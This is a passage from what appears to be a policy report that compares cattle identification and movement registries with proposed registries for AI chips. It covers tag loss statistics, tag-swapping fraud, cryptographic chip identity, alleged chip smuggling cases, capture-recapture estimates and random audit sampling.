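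Their method could estimate tag loss without anyone noticing a tag fall out. Each cow started with two tags, and the researchers compared how many of the 97 cows in the final group still had both and how many had only one. If tags fall out independently and each has survived with probability *p*, the two numbers should be in the ratio *p*² to 2*p*(1 − *p*). For example, if the two numbers were equal, *p* would be two-thirds, and one cow in nine would have lost both tags and so be missing from the comparison.

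These rates are not strictly comparable. Wirtz (2024), in *Ear Tag Loss Rate Calculation Methods*, guidance for the International Committee for Animal Recording, explains that comparisons have often failed because regions calculated loss differently. The basic formula divides the number of replacement tags by the number of animals times the number of tags each one wears. The result depends heavily on which animals are counted. Tags fail more often as they age, so a herd of old cows will have a higher loss rate than a herd of calves wearing the same model.

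People in the industry blame bad fitting at least as much as bad tags. The manufacturers that SRUC interviewed said that even a slight mismatch between the tag and the tool used to apply it can cause losses. Almost two-thirds of the Scottish keepers linked losses to farming practices, naming feeders, feed barriers and gates as hazards. According to ABP Daily's *Ear tag retention comes down to best management practices* (2024), the Canadian Cattle Identification Agency puts most problems down to human error and has responded with a training campaign. The Montana results are consistent with this, since the heavier tag did badly only on the ranch that fitted it in an unusual place.

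For most pigs, a lost tag matters less, because the replacement has the same mark and there is no individual history to lose. A tattoo cannot fall out. Tag loss rates in cattle may not apply to pigs, which live much shorter lives but chew each other's tags. The main danger is that an unmarked pig gets mixed with pigs from another farm before anyone notices.

### A spare in the other ear

An animal with a tag in each ear is much less likely to become unidentifiable than an animal with only one tag. Suppose that each tag has a 3% chance of falling out every year and that nobody replaces it. After six years, about 17% of tags will have fallen out (1 − 0.97⁶). If the two tags fail independently, about 2.8% of animals will have lost both (0.167²). Another 28% will have lost exactly one, and the keeper can read the number to reorder from the remaining tag.

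Replacing lost tags promptly helps even more. If the keeper checks the herd once a year and replaces any missing tags, an animal becomes unidentifiable only if it loses both tags in the same year. At an annual loss rate of 3% per tag, the chance of this happening at least once in six years is about 0.5%.

The table repeats the calculation with the Irish replacement rate and with the best result from the Israeli farm.

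| Yearly loss per tag | A particular tag gone after six years | Both tags gone after six years | Both gone in the same year at least once in six years, with yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (illustration) | 17% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 4.6% (Ireland) | 25% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 11% (Israeli dairy farm) | 50% | 25% | 7.0% |

Real tags probably do not fail independently, because both of an animal's ears go through the same feeder. Suppose that a tenth of cattle live on farms where 20% of tags fall out each year, and the rest live on farms where 1.1% do. The average loss in the first year is still 3%. But after six years without replacement, nearly 6% of all cattle will have lost both tags, about twice as many as the simple calculation predicts. More than nine in ten of those animals will be on the high-loss farms. SRUC found some herds with replacement rates far above the average, and some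 of their keepers said that this was typical of previous years.

### When a replacement breaks the history

According to guidance from the Isle of Anglesey County Council in Wales, a pair of approved tags and a passport must stay with an animal throughout its life. In Britain a replacement tag carries the original number, so an animal that has lost one tag keeps its history without any change to the database.

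An animal that has lost both tags is harder to identify. If it is the only untagged one in the herd, its keeper can check the other animals' tags against the holding register to see which number is missing. If two similar cows are untagged, the keeper may have to guess. A wrong guess swaps their histories, and both records will still look normal.

New Zealand has had a different problem, because there a replacement electronic tag has a new number. OSPRI's *NAIT Review* (2018) sets out the procedure for a tag that can no longer be scanned. The keeper gets permission to remove it, fits a new one, and registers the animal again, linking the old printed number to the new electronic one. If the old tag is missing and nobody knows its number, the keeper can't make this link. For these animals the review proposed a "post-breeder" tag, which would preserve their movements from that point on. Their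 earlier movements would stay in the database under the old number, and the registry would never record that animal's death.

Missing tags also disrupt movement records. Consultants working for the review noted that a buyer may be unable to confirm the arrival of an animal the seller has recorded as leaving.

Nobody knew how common any of this was, because farmers rarely reported tag losses formally. They were supposed to tell the manufacturer, which would tell the registry, but they made far fewer reports than the volume of informal complaints suggested, so neither the manufacturers nor the registry could investigate which models were failing. The review recommended a central system for reporting losses. Its consultants presumed that the registry's database already held the retention rates and recommended publishing them so that farmers could choose better tags.

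The review also found that New Zealand farmers were selling or giving spare tags to each other. If a neighbour fitted one of these tags and did not register the animal, then once the animal moved, the database could not show where it had been born. The review proposed making it an offence to use a tag on any farm except the one it was issued for. It also suggested matching the supply of tags to the number of animals on each farm. Tighter supply would mainly prevent confusion, but spare tags can also be used to disguise an animal.

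### Swapping tags on purpose

A farmer may want to change an animal's number because the animal's value depends partly on its record. A government department quoted by That's Farming explained that the number gives an animal its description, sex, age, movement history and disease status. Giving an animal another's number therefore replaces all of these details at once.

In "cattle clocking", someone gives an older animal the identity of a younger one, much as a dishonest car dealer winds back a car's mileage. This was a particular concern under Britain's 30-month rule for BSE, because a false birth date could allow a barred animal to be sold to a slaughterhouse. The department warned that this could expose people to infection. Inspectors could catch some large lies about an animal's age by checking its teeth, but teeth show age only approximately.

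One way to get a younger animal's number is to keep its tags after it dies. Food Manufacture's *‘Serious breaches’ of cattle law sees farmer ordered to pay £5K* (2025) reports that a Leicestershire farmer pleaded guilty in August 2025 to 20 offences, including reusing tags from slaughtered cattle and failing to report deaths within seven days. The farmer's solicitor told the court there was no dishonesty or financial motive, so this may have been bad record-keeping rather than clocking. Either way, a dead animal's number remains usable until somebody reports the death, and even then the tag looks valid until somebody checks it against the database.

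Bovine tuberculosis gives farmers a different reason to swap tags. Cattle that test positive go to slaughter, and the government compensates the farmer for their value. A farmer whose best milker tests positive might still prefer to keep her and send a less productive healthy cow to slaughter under her tag. The registry would then list the infected cow as dead while she continued to infect the herd.

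Prosecutors accused three farmers in Pembrokeshire of eight offences of applying tags to the wrong cows, including switching the tags of infected and healthy animals, and four of giving false information, eDairyNews reported. The evidence came partly from freeze brands, which are permanent marks that farmers make on the hide with a very cold iron. Officials had recorded cows with different brands under the same tag number, and somebody had altered one cow's brand. The brands could expose a swap because they were separate identifiers that did not come off with the tags. A cow's passport might not have done so, because two dairy cows of the same breed and similar age can fit the same description.

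### What DNA can prove

Evidence emerged that some farmers in England were keeping infected cattle and sending others to slaughter in their place. Officials responded in 2011 by taking a DNA sample from each animal that tested positive, so that a laboratory could compare it with a sample from the animal that arrived at the slaughterhouse.

DNA tests also helped to convict a farmer in Dorset. Officers inspected the farmer's cattle in July 2017 and returned three days later to find that several had gone. FarmingUK reported that the farmer would not say where. Tests on two of the calves showed that their identities were false. The farmer had ordered replacement tags to change them, and pleaded guilty to six offences, according to Farming News' *Farmer fined for illegal cattle movements*. The farmer had used the replacement system, which is meant to keep an animal's history intact, to falsify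 that history.

Making replacement tags hard to get will therefore leave honest keepers' animals untagged for longer, but if they are easy to get, a dishonest order will not stand out. If England's 5.5 million cattle (the 2002 figure) each wore two tags and lost them at the Scottish rate of 4% a year, keepers would order about 440,000 replacements annually, more than any agency could investigate.

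A tag that matches the database proves only that somebody attached a tag with that number. DNA is part of the animal, so a laboratory can tell whether two samples came from the same animal. It can also show that a calf is not the offspring of the cow listed as its mother. But to confirm an identity, the laboratory needs an earlier sample, taken when nobody doubted which animal it was. Ireland has shown that sampling every calf is practical. One of the two tags that Irish keepers fit takes a small piece of ear tissue, which is collected to test for bovine viral diarrhoea, not to prove identity.

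Even a perfect DNA match does not show where an animal has been or who has kept it. Laboratory tests are also too slow for routine use at a market, so they work best for checking suspect animals and random samples.

*Branding Practices on Four Dairies in Kantale, Sri Lanka* describes injectable transponders and electronic capsules that sit in a cow's stomach as possibly more secure than tags, with reliable identification above 98% in most cases. A cow can't knock an internal device off on a gate, and removing one from a live animal is difficult, but the device still transmits only a number.

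### Serial numbers and secret keys

A serial number printed on an AI chip's label is like a plastic ear tag. It is cheap and anyone can read it, but someone can move the label to another machine. A serial number stored in the chip's memory is more like an electronic tag. It doesn't wear off, and software can read thousands without copying errors, but altered software or another device could report the same number.

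A cryptographic identity is harder to fake because the chip proves that it holds a secret without revealing it. It works as follows:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives or generates a private key, a secret number that is supposed never to leave the hardware.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate that links the chip's serial number to a matching public key, which anyone may see.
3. An inspector sends the chip a new random number.
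4. The chip uses its private key to calculate a signature for that number and sends it back.
5. The inspector uses the public key to check the signature. Without the private key, nobody could feasibly have produced it.

The random number is different every time, so a recording of an old response is useless. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has already built a unique key into each H100 so that cloud customers can check that the hardware is genuine.

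| Identifier | Nearest cattle equivalent | What a match proves | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Plastic ear tag | Somebody attached a label with that number | The label may be on another machine, or on an empty case |
| Serial number stored in the chip | Electronic ear tag | A device is reporting that number | Another device may be imitating the chip |
| Cryptographic identity | DNA sample | Something with access to that chip's private key is responding now | The chip may be in another place, or in the hands of another company |

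A cryptographic check takes a fraction of a second, whereas a DNA test needs a laboratory. Unlike someone taking a tissue sample from an animal, however, an inspector who receives a valid signature over a network does not know which box it came from. A fake server could forward the inspector's random number to the real chip in another country and return its signature. Location verification is meant to close this gap.

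A chip also needs power to respond. Customs officers inspecting a sealed crate would have to unpack the chips and plug them in, or rely on the printed labels. If a chip that should be running does not respond, the missing signature does not show whether it is broken, switched off or smuggled.

The keys need protection too. A well-equipped laboratory might extract a key from a chip and build it into an imitation. A thief who stole the manufacturer's signing key could do far more damage by creating valid certificates for chips that never existed. The closest livestock equivalent would be gaining control of the official supply of tags.

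### Relabelled chips and dummy servers

American prosecutors allege that smugglers have already exploited the weakness of printed labels. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the largest case, a March 2026 indictment of three people connected with an American server manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing AI chips in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user, and another firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The $2.5 billion covers all the purchases, while the department specifically alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025.

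The manufacturer's compliance staff audited its customer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a government inspection that December, security cameras recorded one defendant and a broker allegedly moving serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes.

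That defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

If the allegations are correct, this was the chip equivalent of a tag swap. The labels could match the purchase records because they would have been put there to do so, and checking more of them would not have helped. Inspectors could have exposed the swap by switching on a few machines and requesting a signature from each, because a replica that does not work cannot produce one. If only a tenth of the servers had been fakes, testing 30 at random would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would have had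 to choose the machines themselves and make sure that none could forward the request to a real server elsewhere.

In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described a complaint alleging that workers at several American warehouses removed the labels from real Nvidia chips and relabelled them with the name of a nonexistent company. The shipping papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. A cryptographic identity would have survived the relabelling, so investigators who later found the chips could have traced them to their last registered holder. But it would not have stopped the chips at the border unless someone had opened the crate and tested them.

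Many of the allegations involve no false identifier. In a related case described in the same announcement, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips with falsified shipping papers. In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges over servers that allegedly went to China through third countries with false paperwork (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). EconoTimes also describes a Florida case in which the supposed buyer of the chips was a property company that had never completed a property deal. In cases like these, the papers could list every serial number correctly and still misidentify the customer.

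### Which tag failures would recur with chips

Chips would mostly avoid accidental loss of their identifiers. Cattle need a second tag in case one catches on a gate and comes off, but a chip registry would not need a spare identifier for that reason, because the number or key is inside the chip. A printed label would still be useful for chips that are in sealed boxes or no longer work.

Replacement would still be a problem for a chip registry, because data centres regularly swap out broken chips and each new chip has its own identity. If nobody reported the swap, the record would describe hardware that was no longer there. One advantage over livestock registries is that a data centre can return a broken chip, whereas a farmer cannot hand in a tag that fell off in a field. The registry could require the chip's return before closing the old record, so that a holder could not report a working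 chip as broken and then sell it.

Secure hardware identity would make it much harder to pass off one chip as another or reuse a scrapped chip's number. That would deal with the equivalents of clocking and tuberculosis swaps if inspectors tested the hardware and the keys stayed secret. Older chips without a suitable key would still be identified only by their labels, so smugglers would have a reason to prefer them.

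It would do nothing about unreported sales or buyers who lie about how they will use the chips. Consultants to New Zealand's review concluded that the technology used to identify animals mattered less than sound procedures for collecting and checking the data. That is probably half right for chips, because a registry facing organised smugglers would need both better technology and better procedures.

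## How complete are the registries, and how can anyone tell?

Identifying an animal correctly helps only if the registry has a record of it. A registry can lack records of real animals or movements, and it can hold records of animals that are dead or never existed. Both errors are hard to detect from the database alone, because a missing animal leaves nothing to look up and a false record looks like any other. Measuring either error requires comparing the database with evidence from outside it.

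### What auditors found in Britain

The National Audit Office's 2003 audit of Britain's cattle database found gaps and conflicts in the histories of one in eight living cattle. It also found that officials were unsure where 2% of the animals were. These figures are more than twenty years old, but the audit is still useful because it explains where each number came from.

The computer detected some problems automatically by comparing each new report with the existing records, and a quarter of reports produced an anomaly. Staff gave priority to births, because the work on BSE depended on knowing each animal's age and mother, so movement anomalies arrived faster than staff cleared them. The backlog grew eightfold in three years and peaked at 1.7 million in December 2002. Staff had cut it to 1.2 million by September 2003, after the ministry provided an extra £270,000 for the work.

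A computer can find an anomaly only when two records conflict. If a seller reports that a cow has left and no buyer reports her arrival, the registry has no current location for her, and somebody can investigate. If neither reports the sale, she stays on the seller's list. A shrinking backlog of anomalies therefore shows that staff are dealing with the known problems, but it is little evidence of how many sales go unreported.

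The auditors found missing births by comparing the numbers of male and female calves in the database. Cows have roughly as many male calves as female ones, but English dairy farmers had registered far fewer males. The difference suggested that at least 75,000 male dairy calves a year, about a fifth of the total, were never registered. Farmers had killed them soon after birth, before the registration deadline, because they were worth so little. This method can detect missing births only when farmers leave out more calves of one sex than the other.

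To check movements, inspectors compared the database with the farms' own registers. Their results suggested that around 48,000 cattle in England, or 0.8% of the herd, had made a move that the farmer had written down but not reported. The total with unreported moves was probably higher, since a farmer who forgets to report a sale may also forget to write it down.

Deaths were missing too. Britain slaughtered 758,000 cattle during the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, but the British Cattle Movement Service never got back the passports of 32,600 of them. It wrote to the farms twice but still could not work out which animals had died, so two years later the database showed all 32,600 as alive.

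Officials also checked subsidy claims for 2001 against the database and found discrepancies for one in 30 animals, including 93,000 missing movements. Farmers disputed many of these, saying that they had posted the cards or that someone had typed in the details wrongly. A mismatch shows that one of the records is wrong, but someone has to investigate to find out which.

Slaughterhouse checks could have produced a national error rate, because every animal sold for beef went through them. In one year, Somerset's trading standards officers received 340 reports of cattle arriving with identification discrepancies. But the national meat inspectors kept no detailed count of the animals they rejected, so nobody could calculate a national rate.

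Some gaps were legal. A keeper could ask the Service to link separate pieces of land that they ran as one farm, and then did not have to report movements between them. By May 2003 there were more than 7,000 such links, covering 1.3 million cattle. Officials in Gloucestershire believed that one dealer had abused the rule by linking ten holdings across six counties, with all the cattle registered at an office address where none of them were kept. A chip registry that let a cloud company register all its chips at its headquarters would have the same weakness.

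Even a well-informed keeper can fall behind on reporting. According to the Scottish Government's *Cattle Identification Inspection (CII) statistics* (2025), inspectors who visited the government's own bull stud farm in March 2024 found 31 movements and seven deaths that staff had not reported properly, and five animals with a missing tag. The farm's own register was correct for the movements to and from the stud, and officials used it to update the database. The farm had little obvious reason to hide anything, though a single case cannot establish a national rate.

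### New Zealand's 91%

New Zealand requires farmers to register cattle and deer in NAIT before the animals first leave the farm. OSPRI's *Traceability has improved* reports that farmers did this for 52% of animals in 2018 and more than 91% in 2021.

The Ministry for Primary Industries puts the rate at about 60% of tagged animals "up to 2018" and says it later reached 90%. Neither agency explains its calculation. Most likely the 52% covers a single year and the 60% is a rounded figure for several. The small difference between the later figures could come from rounding or from slightly different dates. By either account, the proportion of animals that moved before anyone registered them fell from roughly 40–48% to about 9–10%.

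That is a large improvement, though OSPRI reported that 15,000 to 17,000 unregistered animals were still moving every fortnight. At that rate, about 400,000 would move each year.

The agency could count unregistered animals because many of them had official tags. When somebody scans such an animal on arrival and reports the movement, the database registers it automatically. OSPRI's 2018 review found that about half of these late registrations happened at slaughterhouses and most of the rest at saleyards or other farms. About half of the animals therefore had no record in the registry until the day they died, which was too late to help anyone control a disease they had carried.

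This method would miss animals that have no tag or that nobody ever scans, so the 91% is best understood as a share of the animals that were eventually scanned.

The database listed about 11 million cattle in February 2018, but the review acknowledged that OSPRI could not assess how completely farmers had registered their animals, because no other national dataset existed for comparison. OSPRI had the same difficulty with farms, since New Zealand had no compulsory list of places that keep livestock. Other countries could compare their farm registrations with government land records.

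The review identified two ways to confirm a recorded movement. An inspector can watch it happen, which would be extremely expensive for every movement, or officials can compare the record with an equivalent document. The obvious document to use was the declaration about the animals' status that a seller sends with them. But the review also recommended eventually letting this declaration replace the seller's separate report to the database. That would save farmers work, but officials could no longer check the seller's record against the declaration, though the buyer's report would still be separate.

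### Estimating what is missing

Officials can estimate how many animals are missing from both the registry and a second list by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count wild animals. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. In a livestock registry, registration takes the place of the mark.

Suppose that a region has 9,000 registered cattle. Inspectors visit farms, markets and roads at random and see 500 cattle, of which 450 are registered. If 90% of the cattle they saw are registered, then 9,000 should be about 90% of the total:

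total ≈ 9,000 × 500 ÷ 450 = 10,000

About 1,000 cattle are therefore missing from the registry, although the inspectors saw only 50 of them. With a sample this size, the true total number of cattle could be anywhere from roughly 9,700 to 10,300 because of sampling error alone.

Bad records can cause larger errors. If 500 of the 9,000 registered cattle are dead, only 8,500 living ones are registered, and the correct estimate is about 9,400. Dead animals in the registry therefore inflate the estimate, and so do copying errors. If inspectors fail to match 25 registered animals to their records because of an error like Britain's extra zeros, they will count only 425 as registered and estimate a herd of nearly 10,600.

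The most important assumption is that inspectors are as likely to see an unregistered animal as a registered one. A farmer who has avoided registering some cattle will probably try to hide them from inspectors too. The table shows how much this matters when inspectors see the same 450 registered and 50 unregistered animals.

| Chance of seeing an unregistered animal, compared with a registered one | Unregistered animals | Total |
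|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Half | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| One tenth | 10,000 | 19,000 |

Nobody can tell from the two lists which row is right. If a herd is hidden so well that no inspector could see it, the estimate will be the same whether the herd has ten animals or ten thousand. Capture-recapture therefore works well for animals that farmers forgot to register, but badly for animals that somebody is hiding.

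A third source helps if it does not depend on the keeper's cooperation. New Zealand's bulk milk tests met this condition, but they could not detect beef cattle or farms that sold no milk. Feed purchases might also reveal a hidden herd, but a farmer could grow the feed or pay cash for it.

### Animals that exist only on paper

Farmers sometimes have a reason to register more animals than they own. British officials described to the National Audit Office one type of tag fraud in which the fraudster bought a barren cow and reported that she had given birth. The Service would then issue a passport for the nonexistent calf, and the fraudster could use that passport to give another animal a false identity.

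Subsidies are a more common motive. In 2003 British farmers mostly complied with the registration rules because they could not legally sell an animal or claim a subsidy for it without the right papers. But if the government pays per animal, a farmer can also gain by registering animals that do not exist.

In Greece, the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which handles fraud against the EU budget, has been investigating subsidy claims for pasture that the claimants had no right to and for livestock that allegedly did not exist. In 2025 the Greek government announced that it would abolish OPEKEPE, the agency that paid the subsidies, and move its work to the tax authority. The allegations concern false declarations, so a registry that relied on the same declarations would not have been an independent check.

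Inspectors find unregistered animals by looking up each animal they see in the field, and invented ones by choosing entries from the registry and asking the keeper to produce those animals. A head count alone can miss invented animals, because a farmer with 300 sheep and 500 on paper could borrow 200 from a neighbour for the day. Borrowing is much harder if inspectors read the tags and visit both farms at the same time.

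Chip holders could have similar motives. A cloud company might exaggerate how many chips it holds to impress investors, or borrow from two lenders against the same chips. A smuggler would want the registry to keep listing diverted chips at their approved address. In the case involving Super Micro's products, dummy servers were allegedly meant to make it look as if diverted chips were still where they were supposed to be.

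### Designs for a chip registry

The simplest proposal for a chip registry closely resembles the cattle database. An article in Asterisk magazine suggested recording each chip's existing manufacturer's number and its owner's name, and updating the entry whenever the chip changed owners, broke or went out of use. A government agency, an international body, an industry association or an independent watchdog could run the registry.

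This leaves open who should report a sale. If only the seller has to, a smuggler can report selling chips to a company that never received them. If the buyer also has to confirm the sale, the smuggler needs an accomplice or a fake buyer. Each report should also name the other party, which British cattle keepers did not have to do in 2003.

A stricter design would follow chips from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking chip production. In the system it describes, officials would follow each new chip through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored data centre, and would normally refuse transfers to places outside the system. This is closer to Northern Ireland's cattle markets, where government staff recorded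 movements, than to a system in which owners report their own.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends a third approach, which combines a central registry with location verification. The registry would provide the address to check, and the location test would provide evidence independent of the owner's paperwork.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is a more modest version of this idea. It would require exporters of advanced chips to check where the chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft's options for doing this include inspections, statements by companies, and signals that a chip exchanges with other computers. In November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill.

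These options are far from equally reliable. A company's statement about its own chips has the same weakness as a farmer's register, because both come from the party whose records are in question. The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them.

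### Counting chips without asking their owners

Factory records could show how many advanced AI chips ought to be in the registry, because so few companies make them. Three firms produce the special memory the chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors.

Sales records are the next source. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI identified the corporate owners of 15.7 million of them, or 78%. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, without naming companies, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

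Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of them. A wider search would find more, because Epoch AI was deliberately looking for the largest data centres. By comparison, Britain was unsure about the location of just 2% of its cattle in 2003.

Investigators can also look for the data centres themselves. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was tiny, but the difference in cooling equipment could plausibly explain the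 result.

| Independent source | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | Chips that nobody registered | Where registered chips went later |
| Sales records | The last buyer the seller knew of | Resales, and buyers who lied |
| Satellite images | Sites using about 10 megawatts or more | Smaller sites, and whose chips are inside |
| Electricity records | Sites with a high, steady load day and night | Small sites that resemble other businesses |

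These sources share some of the weaknesses of farm inspections. Someone who hides chips from the registry can also divide them among small buildings, and electricity records are useful only if the local utility shares them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips becomes difficult well before tracking known ones does.

Factory and sales figures also contain errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to a mistake that had in effect counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the world total by the equivalent of about a million H100s, or 5%. If officials had subtracted the chips in a registry from that total, they would have gone looking for chips that did not exist. The best independent source would be a list of serial numbers from the factories, because officials could then search for particular chips instead of arguing about totals.

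### Chips sold before registration

A new registry also has to record the items that people already own. Before Britain's cattle census of September 2000, the database fully covered only the 40% of the herd born since it opened two years earlier. Adding the older cattle cost £13 million.

Companies that had bought chips before a registry opened would have to declare them, as British farmers did with their cattle. Large cloud companies probably would, since they could hardly hide their data centres. Finding undeclared chips would be the difficult part.

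Unlike old cattle, old chips are listed in their manufacturers' records. Officials could load every serial number into the registry on the first day and cross off the numbers that owners declared. The undeclared chips would include smuggled ones, but also ones that had broken or that their owners had forgotten or thrown away. For each one, an investigator could start by asking the first buyer what happened to it.

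The problem would shrink with time. Most of the cattle that Britain had failed to register at birth went to slaughter within a few years, and chips also break or become too slow to be worth running. But better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, so an unregistered old chip could remain useful to someone trying to avoid the rules for longer than its falling price suggests.

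### How many chips have been smuggled?

The best-known missing chips are those smuggled to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that over 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This appears to come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates 466,000, with a 90% range from 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. The central estimate is about 2% of the world's 20.2 million chips.

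Epoch AI usually gives the total in H100-equivalents, which adjust for differences in chip speed. The estimated number of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than Epoch AI's error in counting Oracle's chips. Simply comparing world production with known ownership therefore could not have detected even smuggling on this scale.

Epoch AI instead combined two estimates. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or missing, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it for undiscovered smuggling, reaching about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each might sell, then adds chips that bypass the dealers, for a total of about 700,000.

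The main uncertainty in the first estimate is how much smuggling gets discovered. If investigators know about 100,000 smuggled chips, the real total is 125,000 at a discovery rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI considered this whole range and took 25% as its central guess, partly because researchers have found similar rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

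The two estimates are also less independent than they look, because they draw on several of the same cases and both depend heavily on what journalists found. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but a smuggler who avoids both the courts and the press would be missing from both estimates, just as a hidden herd is missing from both the registry and the inspection.

Other researchers have reached similar totals with similar methods. Epoch AI borrowed much of the approach for its second estimate from CNAS (2025), an American think tank. CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. It also found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese websites. The stock the sellers mentioned implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable. Two dealers may advertise the same chips, and some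 may advertise chips they do not have.

#### The gap at Megaspeed

One of the largest items on Epoch AI's list came from comparing two counts for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000, or more than a third, unaccounted for.

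The missing chips may have an innocent explanation. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none went to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of 1 December. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Congress that week that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang said Nvidia had not known. *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported new subpoenas from the Justice Department.

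A registry would have given investigators the serial numbers of the 50,000 chips and an earlier reason to ask where they were, though it would not have settled what happened to them.

### Random audits

An agency can discover that chips are missing by inspecting a random sample. Suppose that 2% of the chips in a registry are not at their recorded locations. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 98% chance of being in place, so the chance that 150 of them are all in place is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or a little under 5%. Checking 150 chips therefore gives the agency a just over 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

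The number of checks an agency needs depends mainly on how small a problem it wants to detect. The size of the registry hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of listed chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Measuring how many chips are missing takes more work than detecting that some are. An inspector who found three missing out of 150 would estimate a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to nearly 6%.

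The calculation also requires inspectors to choose chips at random from the whole registry, which would mean travelling to almost as many data centres as there are chips in the sample. Inspectors would prefer to visit a few sites and check many chips at each. Suppose there are 250 equal-sized data centres and all the missing chips are registered to five of them, which are completely empty. Inspectors who check 30 chips at each of five random sites still make 150 checks, but have only about a 10% chance of visiting an empty site.

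Inspectors should also give little or no warning. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" audits, which could follow a predictable timetable, and worries that a company could remove incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. A company with missing chips could also borrow some for the day. Inspectors could prevent this by choosing which serial numbers to check on arrival and requiring proof of each chip's identity.

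Remote checks could cover far more chips. In the most promising method, a trusted computer sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

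Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared remote checks with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner reports that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than remote checks did. The researchers still recommend inspections for following up suspicious results, because remote checks have serious limitations. For example, suppose 2% of honest owners' chips fail to reply on a typical day because they are broken or switched off. These chips will outnumber the smuggled ones whenever less than about 2% of the chips in the registry have been smuggled, and somebody will have to visit the data centre to tell the two groups apart.

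## Why do movements go unreported?

A movement is usually missing from a registry because the report is late or one of the two parties never sent it. Sometimes the rules did not require a report, or the animals crossed into a country with a separate database. Occasionally a keeper is hiding where the animals came from. These gaps look the same in the database, but the remedy depends on the cause.

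### Late reports

The National Audit Office found that in 2003 British cattle keepers missed the three-day deadline for reporting as many as a fifth of movements, and that about 5% of reports came more than five weeks late. An official searching for a month-old movement therefore had at least a one-in-twenty chance of finding no record of it, even if the keeper eventually reported it.

New Zealand gives keepers until 48 hours after the day of a movement to record it. OSPRI's 2018 review reports the share of movements that each group recorded within 48 hours.

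| Year | Farmers | Saleyards | Meat processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 33% | 45% | 77% |
| 2013 | 48% | 68% | 80% |
| 2015 | 51% | 77% | 80% |
| 2017 | 48% | 75% | 87% |
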